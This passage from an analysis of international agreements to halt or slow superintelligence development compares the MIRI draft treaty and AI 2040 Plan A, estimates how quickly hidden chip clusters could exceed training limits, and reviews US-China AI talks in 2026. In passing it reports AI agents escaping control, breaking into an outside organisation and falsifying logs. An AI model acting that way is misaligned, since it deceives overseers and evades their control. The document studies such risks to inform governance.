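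The neutral data centre would reduce the other leaks by limiting what comes out. A million yes-or-no answers amount to 125 kilobytes, far too small to contain the stolen model in *AI 2027*, which fills about 2.5 terabytes. The answers could still reveal a method, since an important idea may fit on one page. The data centre would also hold both sides' most valuable secrets in one building, and Harack and colleagues list its security among the problems that still need research.

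Either side might build a monitoring device that spies on the chips or damages them. To reduce this risk, Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, published designs that both sides vet, and taking apart random samples to examine them. Each additional precaution makes the system slower to build.

### How easy a superintelligence project is to recognise

Katzke and Futerman think the trade-off is mild for superintelligence. They use a test that Vaynman and Tristan Volpe developed for technologies with both civilian and military uses. Inspectors have to see more when the uses are hard to tell apart, and what they see is more sensitive when the technology is deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general has both problems and that a treaty covering all of it would fail. But they argue that a superintelligence project would need the very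 largest data centres, which satellites can see, and that no economy depends on a system that does not yet exist.

The size of the largest data centres makes them easy to see, but this only partly helps with verification, because companies use them both to train models and to serve customers, often with the same chips. An image of the building shows what its owner could do there, but not whether they are training models. Baker and colleagues call the step from locating a data centre to determining its use "a large leap".

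The claim about integration is true of the finished system but not of its predecessors. The model a company sells to banks and hospitals this year may be the starting point for next year's, and the armed forces may be using it too. To rule out a superintelligence project, inspectors would need access to that model and the computers it runs on.

Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping large training clusters away from military AI systems, so that inspectors can visit one without seeing the other. This is sensible and probably cheap if governments plan for it. But if military sites are exempt from inspection, they become the best place to hide a forbidden project. Harack and colleagues propose research into data centres built in containers, which inspectors could check before the armed forces moved them to a secret location.

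Inspectors' task also depends on what an agreement forbids. If it bans all training above a certain scale, they only need to identify training, and the experiments of 2026 suggest this is possible. If it permits large training runs but forbids those that lead towards superintelligence, they have to judge what a model will be able to do, which its developers often cannot predict. Katzke and Futerman's claim is therefore much stronger for a halt than for a slowdown. They note in a footnote that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computation.

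### How long a hidden cluster would need

Suppose a party hides 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest number that satellites can reliably detect when nobody is hiding them. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. Training seldom reaches this rate, so assume 40% of it, or 4 × 10^14. The cluster then performs 4 × 10^18 operations a second.

Draft agreements would ban training above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. At 10^24, the cluster needs

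10^24 / (4 × 10^18) = 250,000 seconds, or just under three days.

The same calculation gives the other times:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 9.5 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

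If the limit on training compute is low, inspectors have almost no chance of catching a run that exceeds it while the run is under way, so they have to find the chips beforehand. This is why Scher and colleagues, whose limit is 10^24 FLOP, would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. That many chips would take about five years to reach the limit.

The methods that Baker and colleagues describe are meant for thousands of chips running for several months, not for a limit as strict as the draft treaty's. On the assumptions above, 5,000 chips running for three months perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, some 16 times that limit. A verification regime could therefore work as they intend and still miss a clear violation of the treaty.

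A breach of a low limit would not immediately give the cheat a dangerous lead, however. Some near-frontier models in 2025 had already taken four or five times 10^24 operations to train. The hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would have to run undetected for eight years to reach 10^27. A cheat who wanted to get there sooner would need about 100,000 chips, which draw as much power as a small city and are harder to hide. A low limit thus gives the other side time to find a secret project before it becomes dangerous, but it also means having to search for much smaller projects.

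### Better algorithms and scattered training

The table assumes that a given capability always takes the same amount of computation, but better algorithms reduce the amount needed. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, the cluster of 10,000 chips would need less than ten months to train a model that would have taken it eight years. If efficiency tripled each year, a project that needed 100,000 chips at the start could manage with 10,000 after about two years and 1,000 after about four, when satellites would be of little help in detecting it.

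Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on computation can hold indefinitely. In their view, verification should keep the most advanced systems under observation long enough for governments to prepare defences before others can build the same thing. This is reasonable for AI that helps people make weapons or break into networks, but less persuasive for superintelligence, because nobody knows how to build a defence against it. They also mention slowing the trend that makes fixed limits fail, by restricting chip production and the experiments that use the most computation.

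Scher and colleagues start with a low limit for this reason, allow for changing it later, and would restrict research into better algorithms. Koopmanschap and Barten note that nobody has yet worked out how much these restrictions would slow the decline in the number of chips needed for a violation. They expect the search for hidden clusters to fail before the monitoring of known data centres or the tracking of new chips does. Once tracking new chips works, inspectors would have to search only for chips that existed before the agreement.

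Spreading a project over many sites makes this search even harder. Ten warehouses with 1,000 chips each would match the cluster of 10,000 if the connections between them were good enough, and none would draw more than about a megawatt. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training across sites will lose little efficiency, so they apply their checks to small data centres as well as large ones. This protects against the misuse of declared sites, while for undeclared ones Baker and colleagues rely on whistleblowers and on tracking chips from the factory onwards. Spreading out a project does not make its chips easier to obtain, and it probably requires more people to build and maintain the sites.

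### Research that needs few chips

The sensors and chip records described above would not detect two people testing an idea on a handful of chips, even though such an idea may lead to a method that makes a model ten times cheaper to train. A ban on large training runs would still slow this work somewhat, because researchers often need large experiments to learn whether an idea that works on a small model also works on a big one.

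Scher and colleagues propose to ban dangerous research by law and to back the ban with several kinds of verification, which in practice means watching people. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two, both from Scher's institute, include monitoring where AI researchers work. A rival's intelligence service would probably notice if dozens of leading specialists disappeared from public life at once, but a few who kept their ordinary jobs would attract no attention.

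The inspectors would also have to decide which research to forbid. Work on making models easier to control can also make them more useful, and a technique that makes a permitted model cheaper to run may make a forbidden one cheaper to train. Two governments could therefore agree on what a laboratory had done but disagree about whether it had broken the treaty.

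## What an agreement to slow or halt would contain

Governments can prevent some of these disputes by agreeing beforehand on what they forbid, who decides unclear cases and what happens after a breach. Two detailed designs do this in very different ways. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published in November 2025 and since revised, proposes a halt that could last for decades. The AI Futures Project's scenario of July 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes a slowdown that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

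The main ideas are older. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed a worldwide limit on training compute and an agency to enforce it. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposed that the countries that make advanced chips negotiate first and then withhold the best hardware from countries that stayed out.

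| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Training above 10^24 FLOP and research that leads towards superintelligence | Runaway self-improvement and, at first, all new training |
| Still allowed | Existing AI services, small training runs, specialised AI | Slow progress by several companies |
| Members | The United States and China, then as many countries as possible | The United States and China, then others with major AI programmes or chip suppliers |
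| Inspectors | Americans, Chinese and a joint technical body | Each side's auditors in the other's data centres |
| After a breach | Diplomacy and sanctions, then disruption of the project | In the last resort, threats against data centres |
| End | When superintelligence can be built safely | Superintelligence in about 2040 |

### A halt based on limits to training

Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. For training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would submit its code and data in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and need written permission from two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese. Anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP. The technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, even above the main limit.

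Existing models need a separate limit because between 50 and 100 of them had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Governments cannot recall the many models whose weights have been openly released, but they can limit how much developers improve them. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation goes into it, but they know of no reliable way to do so. They describe their numbers as guesses.

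Within 120 days, each country would bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips at least 14 days ahead.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls each year to a third of its previous level. One invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven.

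The United States and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Each could also veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten a limit alone, but only for 30 days. The council would approve short-notice inspections of suspected sites. The consensus rule alone would let either country block inspections of its own sites, so the inspection rules would have to prevent that. Both countries would remain free to investigate each other with satellites and other intelligence.

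The draft agreement treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This helps inspectors considerably, because they would not have to prove what a developer intended. But a company that slightly overran a limit would formally be treated the same as a secret state programme. The draft includes a dispute process to avoid unnecessary reprisals. Members would respond to serious breaches with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could then disrupt the project. Gathering chips in known places would make them easier to disable.

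Scher and colleagues set no end date. They suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a several-year record of solving control problems and broadly agree on methods that work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to do the work. If the council had to agree by consensus to lift the restrictions, either power could prolong the halt indefinitely, and the side that benefited more from the existing balance would have a reason to.

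### A slowdown in public view

According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China would first declare their computing power, and the whole world would pause new training during a long negotiation. The two countries would then move nearly all their chips to licensed data centres, Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A*. Each country's auditors would check the monitoring equipment in the other's data centres, and other auditors would watch the chip factories. Alexander writes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were covered. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare, so the opening pause would have to rely on cruder checks.

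Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that the first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions. One per cent of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count would still be about 200,000 chips, although many different owners probably hold them. Plan A considers a covert Chinese programme under a hydroelectric dam and concludes that it would probably fail.

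After the pause, development resumes with "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely", in words quoted by Axios. Each government regulates its own companies. Data centres that train frontier models would have to publish their designs, training methods and safety techniques, while those that serve customers could keep their work private, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

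*Total research transparency would be nice* argues that publication would let outside researchers study dangerous methods, so that developers could stop using them. Publication would also make it harder for a government to train secret loyalties into a model. But it would give anyone breaking the agreement everything they needed except the chips, so Plan A depends even more than the MIRI draft on knowing where the chips are.

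The slowdown would still transform the economy. In the United States described in the interview's introduction, only 8% of people have paid work by the mid-2030s. A government that signed would keep many of the economic benefits of AI, which makes Plan A easier to accept than a halt. A government that later broke the deal would also start from far more capable systems than under a halt.

To deter either side from breaking the agreement, Plan A has each keep its newest computers on territory that the other can reach. A side that broke the agreement could then lose the machines it needed to profit from doing so. Without this risk, a state on the verge of superintelligence would have little to fear, because its rival could only resume racing. But the plan would also require the United States and China each to expose its most valuable computers to the country it trusts least.

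*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half of a deal because it lacks procedures for making decisions. That is a serious gap in an agreement meant to last more than a decade, since the two sides will have to decide repeatedly how fast is too fast. The MIRI draft has such a procedure, but it can easily end in deadlock.

### What would start or end a halt

The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, focuses on when a ban should end. It calls for an international ban on developing superintelligence until the public approves and scientists broadly agree that development will be safe, according to Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development*. The signatories did not have to agree on limits, inspectors or penalties, which probably made the statement easier to sign. A treaty would have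 to specify who counts as a scientist, how much disagreement is acceptable, and how to measure public approval in a country without free elections. The MIRI draft states the scientific condition more fully but still leaves the details to later negotiation.

A government that does not want to stop now might promise to stop if an agreed sign of danger appears. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* takes a step in this direction by proposing that Presidents Trump and Xi sign a treaty against developing unsafe AI, which would require some test of what is unsafe. Under a conditional treaty, both sides would pause if a test was failed. Each government would have to accept the test, but not its rival's view of the risk. This should appeal to a government that thinks the danger is small. If it values the loss from a pause at 10 units and sees a 5% chance of the trigger, its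 expected loss from signing is only 0.5 units.

Agreeing on the test would be difficult. A rule that covered any agent breaking into an outside organisation without instructions would have stopped both countries' laboratories in July 2026, although only American models were known to have escaped. A narrower rule might take effect too late. Developers would also have a reason to avoid running the test or hide a bad result.

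Scher and colleagues reject waiting for a warning because nobody can reliably tell when a system will develop dangerous abilities. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control how people run it as well as how they train the next one, which is more intrusive than controlling training alone. During the wait, chips also spread and governments may build secret facilities. These objections are strong against postponing everything, but weaker against a treaty whose members set up inspections immediately and make only the pause depend on a warning.

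### Who keeps the lead

Even governments that agree on the danger may disagree about who should be ahead while they slow down. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A makes the deal attractive to China by offering it American algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier. Those are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the agreement instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as "technologically enforced containment". Better verification does not help with this, because each side may object to the terms even if it expects the other to keep them.

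The invented numbers from the earlier comparison of racing and a slowdown can illustrate the room for a bargain. Racing carried a 10% risk of catastrophe if the careful side won and 30% if the careless side won, and a slowdown cut both risks to 2%. Losing to a rival that kept control of its systems was half as bad as catastrophe. If the United States is the careful side and would win the race 80% of the time, its expected loss from racing is 0.21 and China's is 0.50, where catastrophe counts as 1.

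Let *w* be the probability that the United States finishes first under an agreement that both sides keep. The United States then expects to lose 0.02 + 0.49(1 − *w*), and China expects to lose 0.02 + 0.49*w*. The agreement is better than racing for the United States if *w* is above about 61%, and for China if *w* is below about 98%, so any value of *w* between the two benefits both.

The range depends on what the two governments believe:

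| Beliefs | Lowest *w* the United States accepts | Highest *w* China accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Both see the danger | 61% | 98% |
| Both see it, but rate defeat as badly as catastrophe | 73% | 86% |
| Only the United States sees it | 61% | 80% |
| Only China sees it | 80% | 98% |
| Neither sees it | 80% | 80% |

A government that does not see the danger thinks the risk is 2% at any speed. It sees no benefit in greater care, so it will sign only if the agreement improves its odds of winning. If neither government sees the danger, one side's gain is the other's loss, and they have nothing to bargain over.

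On these numbers, an agreement that preserves the existing odds benefits both sides if both see the danger. But if only the United States sees it, China needs better odds than it has now, and the American government would have to make concessions to a rival it considers reckless. An even split is unacceptable to the United States in every row. The calculation leaves out the possibility of cheating, which would narrow the range.

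### Ways to share the gains

The terms of a treaty would affect each side's chance of finishing first, though they could not determine it. Under a common limit at or above the frontier, American companies would stop first, and Chinese companies would continue until they reached the limit about seven months later, if the gap matched its recent average. Such a limit would eliminate most of the American lead even if no research were shared.

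Existing models exceed the MIRI limit, and both sides would keep them, which would preserve the American advantage in deployed AI for a while. Scher and colleagues still list the loss of the American technological lead as a drawback of their plan, because the United States could no longer build on that lead.

If the United States shared its research, as in Plan A, Chinese developers would learn American methods, but American companies would still have far more computing power, about six times as much in 2027 by Rhodium Group's estimate. The American chance of finishing first might therefore stay within the range that both sides could accept, although nobody knows how to calculate that chance from a ratio of computing power. Washington could protect more of its lead by sharing safety research and access to finished models while withholding the methods used to train them. Beijing would gain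 less from this and would depend on a service that the United States could switch off.

Phased limits require less trust at the start. Scher and colleagues propose to begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and to add restrictions as political support grows. They also consider registering data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. Phasing would let each side see whether the other was cooperating before much was at stake, but it would also give a side that meant to cheat more time to hide its chips. It does not determine which side ends up ahead, and a side that expects to lose from the final stage may stop before reaching it.

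Money, market access or lower tariffs could compensate the side that gives up more. It seems more practical for the leader to compensate the laggard than the reverse. The United States has chips and markets that China wants, but it is hard to imagine what China could offer Washington for giving up a military advantage that Washington considered decisive. If that is right, negotiators would do better to preserve much of the American lead and compensate China for accepting it.

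Access to AI chips is the obvious incentive for the United States to offer China. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues is more permissive than current American policy, since it would normally allow members to sell each other AI chips, provided the chips go to monitored sites. Transfers of chipmaking machines would require both countries' consent. Selling China chips but not factories would give it a continuing reason to stay in the agreement, because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory could supply China long after it had left. China would presumably recognise this as dependence and keep building its own chip industry. Every chip delivered would also add to the computing power China could use if it broke the agreement.

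According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, Plan A puts the chance that governments will follow it at only 3 to 15%, compared with 25 to 50% for a race at full speed.

### Other countries and private companies

A deal between the two powers would soon need other members. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only those two paused, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

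Scher and colleagues would encourage other countries to join mainly by offering access to chips. Only members could own or run large numbers of AI chips, and members would normally refuse to sell to outsiders, who could still rent monitored computing power. This works while a few companies control the supply. It is harder to see why Britain, France or Russia would accept rules that the United States and China can each veto. Scher and colleagues expect the strongest states to join only if it suits their interests, and they leave room for more seats on the council, each with its own veto.

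Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. The draft follows a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. A similar arrangement might cover Taiwan's chip factories without requiring China to recognise Taiwan as a state, although those factories matter far more to China and the United States than Taiwan's reactors do.

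The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb. Scher and colleagues consider even one such failure unacceptable for superintelligence, so their draft agreement would have to work much better than the treaty it is modeled on.

Companies would not be parties to the agreement, so each government would have to bind its own companies by law. The United States did this for the chemical industry in 1998, after it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. If it had to take over private chips, it could use its power to take property for public use, with compensation. Plan A proposes that companies publish their training methods, which they may find harder to accept because it would help their domestic competitors as well as China.

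Plan A keeps several developers near the frontier, which also limits how much power any one of them can gain. Critics of the MIRI draft worry about a different concentration of power, in governments that register chips, watch researchers and decide who may train a model. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but answer that a race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence, and that narrow legal powers, openness and international oversight would reduce the risk of abuse. The comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near. If it is decades away, governments would hold the new powers long before the danger that justified them arrived.

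### Chips saved up for a restart

A long halt could make the race that follows it faster. Suppose that countries stop large training runs for five years but keep making chips, and that their stock of chips doubles every year. They would end with 32 times as many chips. If developers could spread the work across all of them, a training run that would have taken ten months at the start would take less than ten days. If researchers also reduced the computation needed by two-thirds each year, training a system with the same capability would take less than an hour.

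The MIRI draft addresses both causes. Besides restricting research, it lets the council limit how many AI chips are made each year, so that members can replace old chips and modestly expand approved uses without building up a reserve. Scher and colleagues chose to keep existing chips because people benefit from current AI services, and they are optimistic that inspection and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. A critic might prefer to destroy the chips and dismantle the factories, after which Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

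Keeping chips also lets governments threaten to resume the race if a rival cheats. Their choice therefore depends on whether they fear a sudden breakout more than being unable to respond to one.

Plan A lets companies keep developing AI, so there is less unused capacity to release at once. But most of the progress it allows comes from growth in computing power, and it holds back improvements in algorithms. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that this makes an unexpected discovery more dangerous, because whoever made it could apply it to a much larger stock of chips. Another participant suggested limiting the chip supply more tightly and letting research continue, and thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years.

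Under the MIRI draft, a state that withdrew would become an outsider and lose the right to run large clusters. An embargo might enforce this rule against a small country, but the United States or China would keep its chips, and the other would have to choose between tolerating this, racing and attacking. A real treaty would need a notice period during which inspectors stayed at the departing state's data centres, so that its rival had time to respond.

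### How long to wait

The scenario calls an indefinite halt Plan S. It argues that the halt would probably collapse within years or decades, perhaps in a worse political climate, and that more time would give secret projects more chances to succeed. Scher and colleagues reply that even five years might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough. They also argue against counting on AI to finish the safety research quickly, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem and those that can may be too dangerous to use.

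Part of this disagreement is about how quickly safety research would reduce the risk and how likely the agreement is to collapse in the meantime. Suppose that building superintelligence carefully today carries a 10% risk, that another year of research would cut the risk to 9%, and that a collapse of the agreement would lead to a race with a 20% risk. Waiting a year is worthwhile if the chance of collapse during it is below about 9%. If the research would cut the risk only to 9.8%, the chance of collapse must be below about 2%. Governments should therefore wait longer if safety research is making steady progress and the agreement is stable, but neither is certain. Under a halt, researchers would have only older models to study, which might slow their progress, whereas under Plan A they would have newer and more dangerous ones.

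Critics who think Plan A is too weak mostly worry about new research ideas rather than chips. One commenter on the announcement argues that researchers will probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wants penalties for spreading new knowledge about AI. Someone points out in reply that Plan A already includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. A Plan A co-author adds that censorship would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but is open to stricter rules if they have political support. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a participant answers a similar worry by saying that large, sudden improvements that work with little computation have been rare, which offers some reassurance over ten years but less over thirty.

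Secrecy would also create a problem. If officials of both governments sat in each other's laboratories and kept the results from the public, as the first commenter proposes, both governments would learn of an efficient method at the same time. Each could then run it in secret on a small number of chips. The agreement would last only if both feared the system enough to leave it alone, even without knowing what the other was doing. The commenter accepts this and hopes only for delay. The same Plan A author concedes that an indefinite halt is a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A".

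## First steps between rivals and how far governments have gone

The MIRI draft and Plan A both need two governments that are ready to negotiate limits, and the United States and China are not. Rivals can still lower tension without a treaty. One can make a small concession and invite the other to reciprocate, or publicly promise to hold back as long as the other does. They can warn each other of accidents, and one can help the other keep control of its systems. The United States and the Soviet Union tried all of these during the Cold War.

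### Small concessions that invite an answer

The American psychologist Charles Osgood set out the first method in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule without waiting for an agreement, and invites the other to respond with a step of its own choosing. The step should be easy to check and must leave the first side able to defend itself. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side resists just enough to restore the earlier position, then tries again.

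The usual example is from 1963, when President Kennedy announced in a speech on 10 June that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, the two governments agreed on a hotline ten days later, and in August they signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this "the Kennedy experiment" and thought it supported Osgood. But test-ban talks in Moscow were already planned, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides eight months earlier, so it is hard to tell how much the announcement contributed. In September 1961 the Soviet Union had broken an earlier testing moratorium of almost three years with a long series of tests that it had prepared during the moratorium.

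A concession is useful mainly because the rival's response is evidence of whether it wants restraint too. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing wants mutual restraint, and takes a small step. It expects Beijing to reciprocate 80% of the time if Beijing wants restraint, and 20% of the time, to lull Washington, if it doesn't. If Beijing reciprocates, Washington's confidence rises to 80%, and if it does so a second time, to 94%. The slowdown in the earlier comparison with racing needed about a 71% chance of holding, so one reciprocal step would be enough if a Beijing that wants restraint always kept its word.

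However, if answering is so easy that an unwilling Beijing would do it 70% of the time, one answer raises Washington's confidence only to 53%, and it would take seven answers to pass 71%. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues more generally in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a reassuring step has to involve enough risk or sacrifice that a state planning to cheat would rather not take it.

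Other countries could check Kennedy's promise to stop atmospheric tests, because a test would leave fallout they could detect. Most promises about AI can't be checked this way. Nobody abroad can see, for example, that a laboratory has cancelled a training run. An AI version of GRIT would probably have to start with something visible, such as switching off a named data centre for 90 days or letting foreign observers in.

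### Promises that depend on the rival

Kennedy's promise was also conditional, since it would lapse if anyone else tested. A government could likewise promise not to train AI systems beyond a stated scale as long as no developer in the other country did. This would be less risky than stopping unconditionally, provided the government could find out when a developer there had exceeded that scale.

Because American companies are ahead of Chinese ones, a limit set at the American frontier would at first bind only the American companies. Washington would therefore learn very little if Beijing accepted it. Washington would learn more if Beijing promised to give up something it can already do, such as releasing open-weight models that are good at breaking into computers.

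Beijing may be moving partly towards this for its own reasons. It has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that were trained on sensitive data and can hack, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*, published in early December. The House Homeland Security Committee's main worry about Chinese open-weight models was cyberattacks, so such a rule would partly address an American concern. Beijing could also use the rule in the dispute over exports, and as far as is publicly known, it has not offered it as a concession.

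### Helping a rival keep control

The United States twice helped a dangerous rival safeguard its nuclear weapons. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a weapon from being used without a code from higher command. Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160. That December, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, spoke publicly about the locks at an arms control conference in Michigan. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* printed his speech as "Arms Restraint in Military Decisions". American officials wanted the Soviet Union to adopt similar safeguards, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans too.

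McNaughton's speech carried little risk because it disclosed the idea of a lock without the circuit diagrams, and a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. The Soviet Union developed its own blocking devices, but Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep nuclear weapons away from disobedient officers, so it is hard to say how much the speech contributed.

The second, far more ambitious programme began in late 1991, as the Soviet Union fell apart. Congress passed a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. Over the next two decades the programme paid for secure railway carriages, storage sites and missile dismantling, and it helped deactivate more than 7,000 warheads. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the warheads on their territory by 1996. American officials could check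 how the recipients used the equipment. Critics in Congress complained that the money freed Russian funds for new weapons. Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013, and most of the remaining nuclear security work in Russia ended soon afterwards.

Both cases show that a state can help an adversary out of self-interest. They are weaker guides to AI, for several reasons:

- A nuclear lock solved a problem that engineers understood. Nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control, so Washington has no finished device to describe.
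- Sharing methods of control could help a rival catch up, which was not true of locks.
- The Russian government of the 1990s was short of money and knew that it had weapons to secure. China is neither poor nor, on the evidence of its conduct in talks, convinced that it has such a problem.
- Inspectors can count warheads and watch people cut up missiles. A copied model leaves no gap on a shelf.

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares several American decisions about sharing nuclear safety technology. He argues that a state can explain a simple safety technology in general terms, but sharing a complex one requires close contact between engineers, who may reveal secrets about the weapons. AI control is likely to be complex, though some parts are simpler, such as advice on isolating a test environment from the internet or a list of signs that an agent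 is falsifying its logs. American companies learned those lessons in 2026 and could publish them without revealing how they train models. Even this help could backfire if, as in the model of Stafford and colleagues, a modest gain in safety led a developer to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back.

### From Woodside to the Washington summit

The first diplomatic step came in November 2023, when President Biden and President Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, and authorised talks between their officials. The officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal for limits "as being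 a trap".

The two presidents still reached an understanding in Peru that November, affirming that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but the commitment would allow an AI system to analyse warnings for a commander. The statement restrained neither country's AI development, and neither government was known to want machines deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, so both gave up very little. Sullivan valued it mainly as proof that they could agree on anything about AI.

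Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found little interest. Interest grew in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted access to it. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials from both countries quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, still saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

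American veterans of these talks also suspected a Chinese bargaining tactic. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and was in Geneva, doubted that China was as uninterested in AGI as it claimed, and thought it was behind because it lacked computing power. The Los Angeles Times compares this to earlier negotiations on trade and cybersecurity, in which Beijing pleaded that it was behind and won concessions Washington later regretted. If so, American officials may disagree about whether the same Chinese statement is reassuring or a trick.

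A second kind of danger became public on 18 September. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN report about an American intelligence analyst who had used a chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship. The resulting intelligence report wrongly claimed that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. The episode shows how ordinary errors could bring the two armed forces into contact even when no system has escaped control.

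Two days later, China's vice-premier He Lifeng met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York for eight hours. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that out-of-control agents were among the main risks on which the two sides hoped to find common ground. Huxiu notes that the dates are close, but neither government has linked the talks to the ship.

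At the Washington summit later that week, the United States and China committed to a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's foreign ministry calls the talks the China-US AI Dialogue. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so they are not specifically about superintelligence.

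Neither government explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that the thresholds and the content of any notice were unclear. Huxiu reported that the two sides had not settled who would decide what counted as a serious threat to national security, and that Beijing did not want Washington to decide alone. Greer had kept chip controls off the agenda, although they had been China's main interest in Geneva.

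### Shenzhen and the November round

According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that he wanted and expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. That would be a real step towards sharing test methods, but testing before release could still come too late for an internal prototype like the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

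Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. China's official account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Bessent may therefore have turned a general remark into a specific commitment, or both presidents may have meant it and preferred not to sign anything.

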